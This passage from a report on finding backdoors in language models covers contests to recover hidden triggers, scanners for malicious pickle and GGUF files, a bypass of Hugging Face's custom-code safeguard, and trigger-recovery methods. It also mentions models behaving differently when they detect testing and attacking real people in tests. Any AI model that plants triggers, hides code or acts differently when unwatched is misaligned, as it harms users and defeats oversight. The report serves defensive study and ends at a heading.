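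Governments also test models before or around release. Muncaster (2026), in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI models attacked real people and organisations during tests by the UK AI Security Institute. Such tests can evidently reveal serious behaviour that nobody requested, but in those cases the test provided the conditions that brought the behaviour out. A planted trigger might require conditions that no tester has thought to create.

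None of these tests covers a fine-tune or quantized copy that someone else made afterwards.

### What wider red-teaming would require

Red-teamers can look for any kind of bad behaviour, not only jailbreaks, and Anthropic's exercises with deliberately misaligned models suggest that this wider search can work. In one exercise, an automated auditor identified seven of ten models instructed to behave oddly, without human help. In another, it rated all four subtly misaligned models as worse than their normal counterparts. A person working with an automated agent later identified all three models that had been trained to sabotage Anthropic, without wrongly flagging either of two normal ones.

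These results are encouraging, but most of the targets were easier to find than a well-hidden backdoor. The contest was the only case in which Anthropic made a sustained effort to hide the flaw. Anthropic's misaligned models also tended to misbehave in many situations, which gave auditors many chances to notice, while a backdoor with a rare trigger may give them none.

To look for backdoors, testers would need to check for more kinds of behaviour, including insecure code, false answers, unexplained hostility or favour towards particular people and companies, and unrequested use of tools. They would also need to vary the circumstances as well as the wording, by sending the same request with a different date, language, organisation or set of tools and comparing the replies. They would then need to investigate any change in the replies that the new circumstance does not justify.

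Testing every combination of 100 topics, 20 languages, 12 dates and 10 sets of tools would mean 240,000 combinations, or 36 million prompts at 150 prompts each. Testers could reduce this by choosing combinations so that every pair of circumstances occurs together at least once. That might take as few as 2,000 combinations, since there are 2,000 pairs of topic and language. It would cover a trigger that depends on any two of the listed circumstances, but could miss one that depends on three, or on something that isn't listed.

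Testers would also have to keep searching after finding an input that works, collect many such inputs, and work out which are ordinary jailbreaks, perhaps with a measure such as curvature. That requires access to the weights, which customers of a closed model don't have. And they would have to repeat the work whenever someone fine-tuned, merged or compressed the model.

Wider testing is also weaker if the model can tell that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test, and let that affect a real choice, in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little indication of how the model's behaviour changed as a result. None of this suggests that Mythos 5.2 has a backdoor. But Hughes and colleagues think that the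 most dangerous triggers would depend on a model's awareness of its situation rather than on particular words. An attacker could in principle plant a behaviour that appears only when the model concludes that it is in real use, and any test the model recognised would then miss it.

Failure to find a behaviour is therefore weak evidence that it is absent. Anthropic similarly warns about comparing failure rates from its own audits, since a low rate may mean only that the auditors did not find the setup most likely to cause the failure. IAPS's *AI Integrity*, a report on backdoors and secret loyalties, recommends testing behaviour, analysing the weights, checking training data and monitoring the model in use. It describes all four methods as significantly underdeveloped and says market incentives alone are unlikely to fund the research.

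## How long people take to find a backdoor they know is there

Several organisations have planted hidden behaviours in models and challenged people to find them. The searchers know that something is there, and they often have the model's weights and the chance to win a prize. Their results therefore measure only the search, not how long it takes for someone to suspect a backdoor.

### The Jane Street puzzle

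In 2026 the trading firm Jane Street put backdoors into three large language models and offered $50,000 for the best attempts at finding the triggers. It announced the contest on 13 February in the sponsors' notes to an episode of Patel's *Dwarkesh Podcast*, *Dario Amodei we are near the end of the exponential*. Entrants had until 1 April, 47 days later. According to the notes, the firm wasn't sure the task was possible.

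All three models were versions of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model with 671 billion parameters. According to zxsimon in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, a write-up by a team of two, Jane Street apparently used 20,000 GPU hours for the training. Entrants could download the full weights or send prompts through an interface that returned the model's answers and its activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing a prompt. Jane Street also provided a warm-up model with seven billion parameters, which takes far less computing power to run.

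According to Jane Street's update on the results, which tushard relays in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, about 15 people found the warm-up backdoor. Three found the full trigger and behaviour of model 1, and nobody fully identified the backdoor in model 2 or model 3. Kruger (2026), in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, puts the number of entrants at about 100, so roughly 85% did not find even the warm-up backdoor.

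The typical search time is therefore unknown for all four models, except that it was longer than the contest. The figures are more useful as a guide to how many searchers a defender might need. If each entrant had the same independent 3% chance of solving model 1, a company that hired one of them would probably have learned nothing. It would have needed 23 for an even chance:

$$
1 - (1 - 0.03)^{23} \approx 50\%
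$$

This is only a rough guide, since entrants differed in skill and could read one another's posts.

The warm-up trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, which made the model recite the golden ratio in English words. Jane Street planted this backdoor but did not know exactly what would set it off. It found that the trigger was broader than intended and often fired on any mention of pi. The trigger may also have been weaker than intended. A participant in ricsonc's *Frequently Asked Questions / General Support*, Jane Street's help thread, reports testing the opening digits of pi at six lengths. The golden ratio appeared in 8 of about 1,200 randomly sampled answers, and never when the model always chose the most likely next token. The participant found that casual mentions of pi or pie worked better.

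Model 1 had a stranger trigger, a starting board for the Game of Life drawn with full stops and capital O's. In this mathematical game, each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. Given a board, the model worked through the cells and produced the next board. Jane Street has not disclosed the triggers of models 2 and 3.

### Convincing wrong answers

On 23 March, Kruger announced that he had solved all four models. He had worked on them for six weeks in his spare time, renting clusters of GPUs and logging more than 5,000 test results. To check a possible trigger, he asked the model to say "I hate you" 100 times, a test he borrowed from Anthropic's work on sleeper agents. The large models refused, but each complied when he put his proposed trigger in the system prompt, where an operator's instructions go.

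Kruger's evidence looked good. For model 1 he proposed the date October 2025, and he found that other months of 2025 and October of other years had no effect. Another entrant congratulated him on completely solving the challenge. But when Jane Street announced the winners on 12 May, its answers for the warm-up and model 1 were nothing like his, and it reported that nobody had identified the other two. Kruger added a correction to his post saying he had been wrong on all three.

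Kruger now thinks he was seeing role-play. The models readily take on whatever character or setting the system prompt suggests, and in that role they may do things they would otherwise refuse. He had found something closer to a mild jailbreak than to a backdoor. Jane Street saw the same mistake in many entries. When some people greeted the models with "hello claude", the models identified themselves as Claude, Anthropic's model, but this was a known quirk unrelated to the planted backdoors.

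The contest's theme also led Kruger to expect a trigger based on a date, because the models' names contained the word "dormant" and one of their makers had listed the sleeper agents paper among his interests. He had analysed how Jane Street's training changed the weights of model 1 and listed the tokens most closely associated with those changes. The list contained many full stops and O's, which make up the trigger, but he discarded them as noise and kept "October". Jane Street later named this kind of analysis as one of the three winning approaches.

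tushard took more care to rule out accidents by changing one detail of a prompt at a time. Asked for code to check a user's login, model 1 normally wrote a version that hashed the password, meaning that it scrambled the password before looking it up. With the system prompt "Current year: 2025." it compared plain passwords instead, which is insecure. Removing the colon restored the safe version, and so did changing the year to 2026. But a system prompt that just said "Hello." also produced the insecure code. The original contest entry, tushardahiya's *What i found in my attempt in solving the challenge*, was confident of "a real trigger family". The later write-up accepts that this was not the backdoor Jane Street had planted.

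A company that found such behaviour would still have good reason to reject the model, whether or not anyone had planted it. But the company would be wrong to conclude that it had found the backdoor and could make the model safe by blocking that phrase.

zxsimon's team ran a different kind of check. They used an automated search to find strings that made model 3 repeat "REF" endlessly, and similar strings for the other two models. The search found no reliable strings for these outputs in the original DeepSeek-V3, and it did much worse when they swapped the target outputs between models. That is fair evidence that Jane Street's training had something to do with the behaviour. It does not show that Jane Street intended it, because training a backdoor can have side effects. The team's answer for model 1 also turned out not to be the planted one.

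The three entries disagreed with one another as well as with Jane Street.

| Model | Kruger | tushard | zxsimon | Jane Street's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | The phrase "The Dormant One" | | Strings related to pi | First 15 digits of pi |
| Model 1 | The date October 2025 | Certain system prompts, some giving a year | A string that leads to repetition of "ODE" | A Game of Life board |
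| Model 2 | The name "Edward Earth" | A request formatted as a tool call | A string that leads to repetition of "Secret" | Undisclosed |
| Model 3 | "The Dormant One" and similar phrases | A made-up record of earlier tool use, unconfirmed | A string that leads to repetition of "REF" | Undisclosed |

Any long search is likely to produce false leads. If an ordinary model gave a strange answer to one prompt in 500, someone who sent 5,000 prompts would collect about ten strange answers without typing the trigger. People who have been told that a backdoor exists are also more inclined to believe that one of the ten came from the backdoor. Running the same prompts on the original model, before the backdoor was added, rules out many of these leads, but not strange answers that are side effects of the backdoor training.

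The kind of response a backdoor triggers also matters. Models often comply with requests they earlier refused, for many reasons, but it is much harder to explain as an accident when a model given only a grid of symbols correctly calculates the next board of the Game of Life.

### A working input in 17 seconds

An earlier contest distinguished between finding any input that produces the malicious output and finding the planted trigger. In the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, organisers planted 1,000 triggers in each of two models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 6.9 billion. Ten triggers led to each of 100 malicious outputs. Competitors received the weights, the clean original models, all 100 outputs and 200 of the triggers. They had to find the other 800.

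*Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024) is an account by a team that won one of the contest's tracks. The team tuned Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the automated jailbreak search described earlier, which cut the average time to force a chosen output from 120 seconds to 17 on a single GPU. They could produce all of the malicious outputs, and other leading teams did about as well.

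But no team identified the planted triggers. The organisers scored each answer by how closely its text matched the real trigger. Random guesses scored about 14–16% because some tokens matched by luck, and the best competitor scored no more than 17%. Measured from the level of guessing, that is at most

$$
\frac{17 - 14}{100 - 14} \approx 3.5\%
$$

of the way to a perfect score. The search kept finding other strings that produced the same outputs. Even when Straznickas and colleagues started it at a real trigger in the smaller model, it stayed there only about a third of the time and otherwise moved to something that scored better.

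This contest's results would have satisfied a defender who measured success by the malicious output, but not one who needed the actual trigger, for example to search old message logs and learn whether anyone had used the backdoor. A string that an optimiser invented would be useless for that search.

### What shortened the search

The training data made the clearest difference in a contest that Anthropic ran among its own and outside researchers, described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025). One team trained a model to pursue a hidden aim, and four others investigated it without knowing the aim. The model had learned to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Its training documents described 52 such flaws. Anthropic then trained it to exploit 47 of them, and it also exploited the other five without that training.

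The four teams had different levels of access to the model and its data. The three that could examine the training data uncovered the hidden aim, and the fourth did not. The data included documents about the flaws, so a team could search for those instead of having to provoke the behaviour. Four teams are too few to measure how much the data helped, and the hidden aim was not a backdoor, since it affected the model's behaviour without any special trigger. But *Narrow secret loyalty dodges black box audits* reports a similar result for a narrower planted behaviour, which dataset monitoring could detect but audits that relied on the model's answers struggled to find.

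Anthropic also got information from the model alone by having it write both sides of a conversation. The user's turns sometimes contained information that the model would not give as the assistant. People who can only send prompts may therefore have better options than asking the model directly, if the interface lets them have the model write the user's turns.

A clean copy of the original model also helps, because it shows what the attacker's training changed. zxsimon's team compared the warm-up model with its original and exaggerated the differences between their weights. The altered model began to recite the golden ratio without any trigger. Once the team knew the output, an automated search quickly found inputs that produced it, and most of these mentioned pi. The same approach failed on the large models, partly because the team couldn't tell which of the odd outputs was the planted one.

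A backdoor is easier to find with a hint about its behaviour. In the 2023 contest, competitors knew which outputs to look for and could test each candidate trigger in moments. Jane Street's entrants had to decide what counted as abnormal, and several spent weeks on the wrong behaviour. Straznickas and colleagues warn that a real defender would have no list of outputs or sample triggers, and might not have the clean original model. They add that detecting tampering is probably much easier than working out the trigger.

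Small models and clean comparisons may still not be enough to find a backdoor. In July 2026, Vulcora's *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* released seven versions of a 135-million-parameter model. One demonstrated the mechanism with a published prompt, five were decoys, and one had a secret trigger sentence. The prize doubled each day until 20 July. Vulcora had cryptographically committed to the answer in advance and was to publish it on 21 July.

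Vulcora reports that every published scanner it could run on these models missed the backdoor, and that a couple of them rated a clean model as more suspicious than the backdoored one. A company that relied on one of those might have rejected the clean model and installed the backdoored one. Vulcora also reports that it can't recover such a trigger itself. Because Vulcora built the models and chose the scanners, its result applies to one unusual design and is not a general failure rate.

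### Why real searches should take longer

Contest organisers tell people which models to examine, but a defender on Hugging Face would have to choose from more than three million public models without knowing whether any of them contains a learned backdoor. The search can't begin until someone has a reason to suspect a particular model, and the detection delay includes that wait. Even then, few companies would spend six weeks of someone's time and use a cluster of GPUs to investigate a suspicion.

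People searching for a backdoor in a contest can also find out whether they were right. Kruger believed for 50 days that he had found the triggers, and learned otherwise only because Jane Street published the results. A company in his position might have blocked the phrases he found, declared the model safe and gone on using it. Only the attacker could have corrected the mistake, so wrongly believing that the triggers had been found could delay the backdoor's discovery much longer than not searching at all.

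Real discovery could be quicker when many people use the model and the trigger is broad. A test of a few thousand prompts would almost certainly miss a trigger that occurs by chance in one ordinary prompt per million, but a service that receives a million prompts a day has a 63% chance of encountering it on the first day. Attackers may also make their triggers broader than they intend, as Jane Street did with pi.

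Someone still has to notice and report what happened. A user who mentions pi and gets a long recitation of the golden ratio will probably find it odd, but a programmer who gets working login code that skips password hashing may just use it.

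## Scanning model files for hidden code

Malicious code in a model's files is readable as soon as someone uploads them, so a file scanner can look for it in seconds without running the model or knowing any trigger. By contrast, people can search for a learned trigger for weeks without finding it.

### What a scanner does

A scanner first identifies a file's format, since the extension can be misleading. It then lists whatever the computer would execute when loading the file and checks that list against its rules. These rules can be a denylist, which flags only functions listed as dangerous, such as those that start other programs, or an allowlist, which flags every function not listed as safe. The scanner can also compare the file's layout with its actual length to find data where the format allows none.

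A denylist misses any dangerous function its authors did not think of, while an allowlist flags harmless models that need an unusual function. PickleBall, a tool that builds a separate allowlist for each software library, blocked all 84 malicious files in its makers' test collection. But it also rejected 51 of the 252 harmless ones, according to *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026).

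### Pickle files

Pickle files need the closest inspection because loading one runs the instructions in it. Some instructions import a function from software already on the computer, and others call that function with values stored in the file. Hugging Face lists the functions that each pickle file imports and highlights any that look suspicious.

Function names are often not enough to identify an attack. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) inspected 21 pickle files from popular repositories that Hugging Face had labelled unsafe, and found all 21 harmless. Most were versions of YOLO, an image-recognition model, which use a general-purpose Python function to fetch one of their own components. An attacker could use the same function, so three well-known scanners, PickleScan, ModelScan and Fickling, flagged every file.

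DITTO, a scanner built by Qin and colleagues, also examines how the file uses each function. It steps through the instructions, but replaces every risky operation with a symbol and records which later steps depend on it. A language model then checks whether the risky steps belong to normal loading. Leaving out the routine steps shortened the average record by 89% and cut false alarms from 50 to 7 among 959 harmless files.

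DITTO's accuracy depends heavily on which language model reads the record. With GPT-4.1-nano, it missed 24 of 92 malicious files, all of them obvious demonstrations rather than harmful attacks. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, it classified every file correctly. An attacker could also add text meant to mislead the language model. DITTO still detected the attack in a test of this, which its developers describe as preliminary.

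A company can avoid the problem by refusing pickle files, though it would have to give up some popular models. Qin and colleagues found pickle files in 929 of 10,023 popular repositories created in the year to June 2026, including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

### Safetensors, GGUF and the chat template

A safetensors file gives a scanner much less to check, because it holds only a header and numbers. Düzgün points out that the loader rejects a file unless its declared tables of weights fill it exactly, so an attacker can't attach a program to the end. In a 2021 demonstration called EvilModel, researchers hid malware in the weights themselves. But loading a safetensors file would not run such malware. The attacker would need other software to extract and start it.

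One of the November 2026 attackers could hide a trojan in GGUF files because the programs that run them read only the parts that the header points to. A scanner can find such data with a subtraction:

$$
\text{unexplained bytes} = \text{file length} - (\text{start of weights} + \text{end of last table})
$$

The scanner measures the gap between the end of the last table and the start of the weights, which should be zero or very close to it. It needs only the header and the file's length. This saves a great deal of work, since the GGUF repositories on Hugging Face held 2.56 petabytes of weights in November 2026, according to Faisal. The scanner should flag any unexplained data, even if an antivirus program does not recognise it as malware.

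Düzgün reproduced two further hiding places in the laboratory. Düzgün's free tool, gguf-radar, checks for all of them and can rebuild a clean file. Rebuilding doesn't change the weights, so any learned backdoor remains.

The chat template needs a separate check in every format. Outside GGUF, it is usually in its own file, so a scan of the weights alone would miss it. Elliott (2026) warns in *The Program You Never Read* that users may scan the weights, get a clean result and never look at the template.

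A scanner can compare the template with the original developer's. Since so few distinct templates are in use, a hub could recognise the familiar ones and leave only the others for a person to review. The reviewer would look for text that the template adds to the conversation, especially text it adds only when the user writes certain words. People also change templates for good reasons, such as fixing a bug, so a difference from the original doesn't prove an attack.

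A scanner also has to look for more than code that could take over the computer. Düzgün explains that many programs for running GGUF models process the template in a restricted environment, where it can't reach the operating system. The November attackers did not need to escape that environment, because their templates only added instructions for the model to follow.

### Custom loading code

Some models need their own Python code to load. The repository supplies it as separate scripts, so even a model with safetensors weights can come with malicious code. Hugging Face's loading libraries are supposed to run these scripts only if the user enables a setting called trust_remote_code.

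In 2026 the security company Zafran found flaws that defeated this safeguard in diffusers, a Hugging Face library with about seven million downloads a month. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, explains that the library checked for custom code and loaded it at different points, so a repository could pass the check and still run its scripts. Zafran reported the first two flaws on 19 March, Hugging Face released a corrected version, 0.38.0, on 1 May, and Zafran published its research on 27 July. Zafran also found a similar flaw in transformers, Hugging Face's main library for language models, and said Hugging Face's security team had acknowledged it.

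Companies have to keep their loading software up to date as well as scan what they download, because older versions of diffusers leave users exposed even if they never agree to run custom code. Companies also have to read the scripts in the repository, which a scan of the weights file would not cover.

### The scanners on Hugging Face

The antivirus program ClamAV scans a Hugging Face repository each time someone changes it. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* says this usually takes up to a few minutes. Cisco runs these scans and has extended ClamAV to detect risky code in common model formats. Hugging Face also uses PickleScan, which it built with Microsoft, according to JFrog. The security companies Protect AI and JFrog contribute their own scanners. Since October 2025, Hugging Face's file pages have also shown results from VirusTotal, which checks files with many scanners (VirusTotal, 2025).

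These scanners apply different standards. Protect AI flags any code that would run, whatever its purpose. Its *4M Models Scanned* reports that by April 2025 the company had checked 4.47 million model versions and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models, though much of the flagged code may be harmless. According to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*, JFrog's scanner checks any code it finds for signs of malicious use, to reduce false alarms. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* cautions, however, that "not all malicious models are marked Dangerous" on the hub.

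In tests with Keras, another model format, *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) found that Protect AI and JFrog both flagged harmless models that contained custom functions, and that Protect AI also passed a malicious model. PickleScan labelled all of the study's attack files "not a pickle", although one of them was a pickle file.

Users have to interpret many ambiguous labels. Qin and colleagues found scan results for 8,859 pickle files in the popular repositories they studied, and about a third were labeled "caution". Another 685 had no valid result. The researchers inspected those 685 and found nothing malicious, but users could not have known that from the page.

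### Measured accuracy

Ali and Case tested several scanners on the PickleBall collection and on 41 malicious models they found on Hugging Face. Qin and colleagues used a larger collection of 1,051 files, which included most of the same malicious ones. A dash in the table means the researchers did not test the scanner that way.

| Scanner | Malicious files missed, of 84 | False alarms, of 252 | Hub models detected, of 41 | Files it could not scan, of 1,051 | False alarm rate in the larger collection |
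|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 5 | 16 | 23 | 18 | 28.7% |
| ModelScan | 9 | 16 | 12 | 218 | 4.9% |
| Fickling | 82 | 252 | 33 | 12 | 99.5% |
| ModelAudit | 2 | 91 | 38 | – | – |
| ModelShield | 37 | 0 | 41 | – | – |
| DITTO | – | – | – | 0 | 0.7% |

The two studies reached very different results for Fickling, a scanner made by the security company Trail of Bits. Ali and Case found that it missed 82 of the 84 malicious files, often because it could not read the format. Qin and colleagues found that it missed only 1.2% of the malicious files it scanned. The teams may have used different versions or settings, so a company should test a scanner on its own files before relying on either result.

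Scores also depend on how researchers count files the scanner can't read. Qin and colleagues report that PickleScan missed no malicious files, but they left out files it couldn't scan. These included seven test files that a loading library would open and a scanner would not. A company that treats "no result" as "safe" would let all seven through. The researchers also found a blind spot in how scanners follow pickle instructions, and ModelScan passed both files that used it. JFrog's *unveiling 3 zero day vulnerabilities in picklescan* reports three further flaws in PickleScan.

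Unlike the other scanners, ModelShield, which Ali and Case built, loads and runs each model in isolation and records the model's requests to the operating system, so disguising the code makes less difference. It detected all 29 published disguises in their test, while no ordinary scanner detected them all. ModelShield missed 37 of the 84 malicious files, but 23 of those did only harmless things when they ran, such as printing a message. It might also miss code that activates only for a particular input, date or operating system.

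ModelShield scored perfectly on the 41 hub models because it had found them itself, in a scan of 145,000 models on three hubs in spring 2026. Ali and Case describe only two of the 41 as real-world malware. For a fairer test, they ran the ordinary scanners on 10,000 of the 145,000 models and inspected every alarm by hand. They found eight malicious models, of which ModelShield had detected five.

The ordinary scanners had flagged 565 models to find those eight, so nearly 99% of the alarms were false. The main reason is that malicious models are so rare on a hub. PickleScan detected 94% of the malicious files in the PickleBall collection and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. If it did equally well on a hub where 8 models in 10,000 are malicious, the share of its alarms that were correct would be

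$$
\frac{0.0008 \times 0.94}{0.0008 \times 0.94 + 0.9992 \times 0.063} \approx 1.2\%
$$

In the collection, where a quarter of the files were malicious, 83% of the scanner's alarms were correct. A buyer who saw only that figure would badly underestimate the number of false alarms in practice.

### From upload to discovery

Bulk scanning can cut the detection delay for file-level attacks to hours or days because nobody has to fall victim first. Ali and Case's scan found the fake Qwen2 model, described earlier, after three days. They continued scanning until August 2026 and found two more pieces of real malware, one within an hour of upload and one after three hours. The first of these already had 126 downloads.

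Scanning takes little computing power. ModelShield takes 12.3 seconds for a typical model, not counting the download, and one copy can process about 4,900 models a day. According to Cisco, Hugging Face was adding a model every seven seconds, or about 12,300 a day, when it had nearly 1.9 million models. Three copies of ModelShield could have kept up with that rate.

Human review could take much longer. If the ordinary scanners flagged new models at the rate Ali and Case found, reviewers would have to examine about 700 models a day to find roughly ten malicious ones. A hub also has to rescan a repository whenever its files change, and rescan old files whenever the rules improve.

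### A download that passes every check

Suppose a company downloads someone's fine-tune of a language model as a GGUF file. A code scan finds no pickle files, scripts or known malware in the repository. A template check finds that the chat template matches the original developer's. A format check then compares the file's header with its length. According to the header, the weights start at byte 8,000,000 and the last table ends 4,912,000,000 bytes later, at byte 4,920,000,000. The file is exactly that long, so there are no unexplained bytes at the end. The format check also finds nothing in the other known hiding places.

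If the fine-tuner had trained the model to write insecure code whenever a prompt mentions a certain organisation, the values in the tables would have changed, but not the number, size or position of the tables. All three checks would therefore give the same results. Comparing the weights with the base model's would not reveal the backdoor either, because a fine-tune is supposed to have different weights. A valid signature could show who published the file, but not what that person had trained the model to do.

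The company can be fairly confident that loading the file will not run hidden code, provided that its scanner and loading software have no undiscovered flaws. But the scan does not check whether the model has a learned backdoor. To look for one, the company would have to test how the model behaves or analyse its weights.

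## Recovering triggers by running the suspect model

Trigger recovery, also called trigger inversion, tests a suspect model whose trigger is unknown. A defender searches for an input that makes the model switch behaviour, then adds that input to many unrelated prompts to see whether it reliably causes the switch. If it does, the defender has evidence of a backdoor and perhaps the trigger itself.

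### Why the method suited classifiers

Researchers developed trigger recovery largely for image classifiers, which choose from a short list of labels. According to *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*, the usual approach looks for the smallest set of changed pixels that gives a whole batch of pictures the same wrong label. The defender repeats the search for each label and suspects a backdoor if a tiny patch is enough for one of them. Pixels also suit gradual search because a program can brighten one slightly, measure whether the wrong label has become more likely, and use the result to choose the next change.

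With a language model, the defender has to find both a trigger and the output it produces. This means minimising a loss such as

$$
L(a,b) = -\sum_{x} \log p_\theta(a \mid x \oplus b)
$$

where $x$ is an ordinary prompt, $b$ is a candidate trigger, $x \oplus b$ is the prompt with the candidate added, and $a$ is a candidate output. The loss is low when $b$ reliably produces $a$. But there is no short list of outputs to try. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the number of possible seven-token outputs is

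$$
32{,}000^7 \approx 3.4 \times 10^{31}
$$

and each would need its own search for a trigger. Gradual search also works badly, because no token lies halfway between two others.

Shen, Cheng and colleagues, in *BAIT* (2025), tried to avoid this problem by searching for the trigger and the output together, building up the output one token at a time. They planted the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky" in a Llama 2 model and ran four search methods for 1,000 rounds each. All four ended with a loss of around 4.5, far worse than the 0.1 for the real trigger and output. On a larger set of models, five such methods had an average ROC-AUC of 0.61, little better than guessing.

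Ordinary words can also mislead the search. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which legitimately pushes a review classifier towards "positive". Such words will look like triggers unless a defender excludes them. Longer triggers are hard to recover even when a language model has only a few possible answers. *CSO-LLM* (2026) found that several older methods could sometimes recover a one-token trigger but did much worse than its own method on the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously".

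### How Microsoft's scanner finds candidates

Microsoft's February 2026 scanner takes its candidate triggers from text the model has memorised, so it doesn't have to search the whole vocabulary. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their backdoored models strongly memorised the poisoned training examples and often reproduced them, including the trigger.

The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn. The model continues the text by writing what a user might have typed. The scanner repeats this with 510 decoding settings, or ways of choosing each next token from the model's probabilities. One always takes the most likely token, nine compare several continuations, and the other 500 sample at random in various ways. For 12 backdoored versions of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, this produced 6,120 outputs. Half of the training examples contained the trigger, but the models reproduced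 a wider variety of those than of the clean ones. Across the model families that Microsoft trained, 42% to 95% of outputs contained the trigger.

The scanner then looks for fragments that recur across the outputs. It removes duplicates and standard text, groups outputs that share short runs of characters, and takes the largest group. It keeps the runs from this group that appear in at least a third of the outputs, and joins overlapping runs into longer fragments. Biologists use the same technique, called motif discovery, to find repeated patterns in DNA.

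Finally, the scanner cuts the fragments into pieces of two, five and ten tokens. It treats each piece as a candidate trigger, places it before a few ordinary prompts and scores it.

### The three signals in the score

Part of the score comes from attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens as it processes each new one. In a backdoored model, the tokens of the trigger draw on one another, but the rest of the prompt draws very little on them. The scanner measures this with an attention loss:

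$$
L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) = \frac{\beta}{(N-X)\,X} \sum_{i=X+1}^{N} \; \sum_{j=1}^{X} \bar{A}_{ij}
$$

Here $x$ is the candidate, which has $X$ tokens, and $p$ is the prompt that follows it. Together they have $N$ tokens. $\bar{A}_{ij}$ is how strongly token $i$ attends to token $j$, averaged over the attention heads in a chosen set of layers, and $\beta$ is a weight that Microsoft set to 1. The loss is the average attention from prompt to candidate, because $i$ runs over the prompt and $j$ over the candidate. For a five-token candidate and a 15-token prompt, the average covers 75 pairs. A real trigger should give a low loss.

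Microsoft calls the pattern a "double triangle". Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so a chart of the attention shows one triangle for the trigger and another for the prompt, with little attention between the two. The pattern is clearest when the trigger makes the model print "I HATE YOU" regardless of the user's request. It is weaker when the trigger makes the model write insecure code, because the code still depends on the request.

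The score also includes the entropy, or randomness, of the output. Entropy is higher when a model starts a poem about joy, which can begin in many ways, than when it is about to print a fixed phrase, because the next token is then almost certain. Wang, Zhang and colleagues, who developed the ConfGuard detector, likewise found that backdoored models produce the planted output with abnormally high and steady confidence. Microsoft's scanner penalises candidate triggers that make the model stop at once or repeat a single token, because these also lower entropy.

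The remaining signal is a change in the output. The scanner records the model's answer to the prompt alone, then measures how improbable that answer becomes when the candidate precedes the prompt. It computes a weighted sum of the three signals, averages it over the prompts, and keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals.

As in *ToxScreen*, recognising a trigger is much easier than finding one. *What the Model Cannot See* (2026) found that a related attention score ranked the true trigger first among 192 candidates in every suspect model, but searches guided by the score never recovered the trigger from a random start. Microsoft's method therefore needs the memorised text.

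### How the scanner classifies a model

To check whether a trigger makes the model repeat a fixed phrase, the scanner adds each of the ten candidates to the start of 24 simple questions, such as what the capital of France is and at what temperature water boils. The answers normally differ, but a working trigger makes them nearly identical. The scanner rates their similarity from 0 to 1 and classifies the model as backdoored if any candidate changes the rating by more than 0.5. To check for insecure code, the scanner uses CodeQL, a program that finds known flaws in code, and classifies the model as backdoored if a candidate more than doubles the share of flawed answers.

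This last step makes the scanner less general than its search. The search requires no assumptions about the planted behaviour, but someone has to choose a final test that would detect it. Both tests would probably miss a model that gives one false answer about one person. Microsoft also weighted the signals differently for the two tasks, giving the most weight to entropy for the fixed phrase and to attention for insecure code, so a defender who did not know the task would have to run both versions.

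### Detection and false alarms

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models, 45 that they made themselves and two that they downloaded from Hugging Face. The table gives the number of models detected and, averaged over those models, how closely the best candidate trigger matched the planted one on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Planted behaviour | Model | Detected | Match with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
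| Prints a fixed phrase | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 5 of 6 | 0.89 |
| Prints a fixed phrase | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 | 1.00 |
| Prints a fixed phrase | Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 | 1.00 |
| Prints a fixed phrase | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 10 of 12 | 0.65 |
| Prints a fixed phrase | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 of 3 | 0.99 |
| Prints a fixed phrase | Llama 2, 7 billion, from Hugging Face | 1 of 1 | 0.96 |
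| Prints a fixed phrase | OpenHermes, 13 billion, from Hugging Face | 1 of 1 | 0.86 |
| Writes insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 of 3 | 0.68 |
| Writes insecure code | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 2 of 3 | 0.85 |

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 fixed-phrase backdoors, or 88%, and five of the six that produced insecure code. These are strong results for a method that starts without the trigger, but the experiment covers only two backdoors across many models and training methods. All 41 fixed-phrase models had the same trigger and output, and the other six shared one trigger.

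In 25 of the 41 fixed-phrase models, the best candidate matched the planted trigger exactly. This is a large improvement on the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, in which no team identified the triggers. But the best candidate can also be misleading. In one of the insecure-code models, it was a code fragment that did not resemble the trigger but more than doubled the rate of flaws.

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models in the fixed-phrase test. With so few models, the true false alarm rate could be as high as

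$$
1 - 0.05^{1/13} \approx 21\%
$$

at the 95% level. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold because the words "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," made its answers unusually similar. Even a 1% rate would mean more than 30,000 false alarms if someone scanned every model on Hugging Face.

The scanner wrongly classified five fixed-phrase models as clean. In two, the trigger was missing from the recurring fragments. In the other three, pieces of the planted output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", ranked above the trigger. A person reading those pieces might well have become suspicious.

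### Partial triggers

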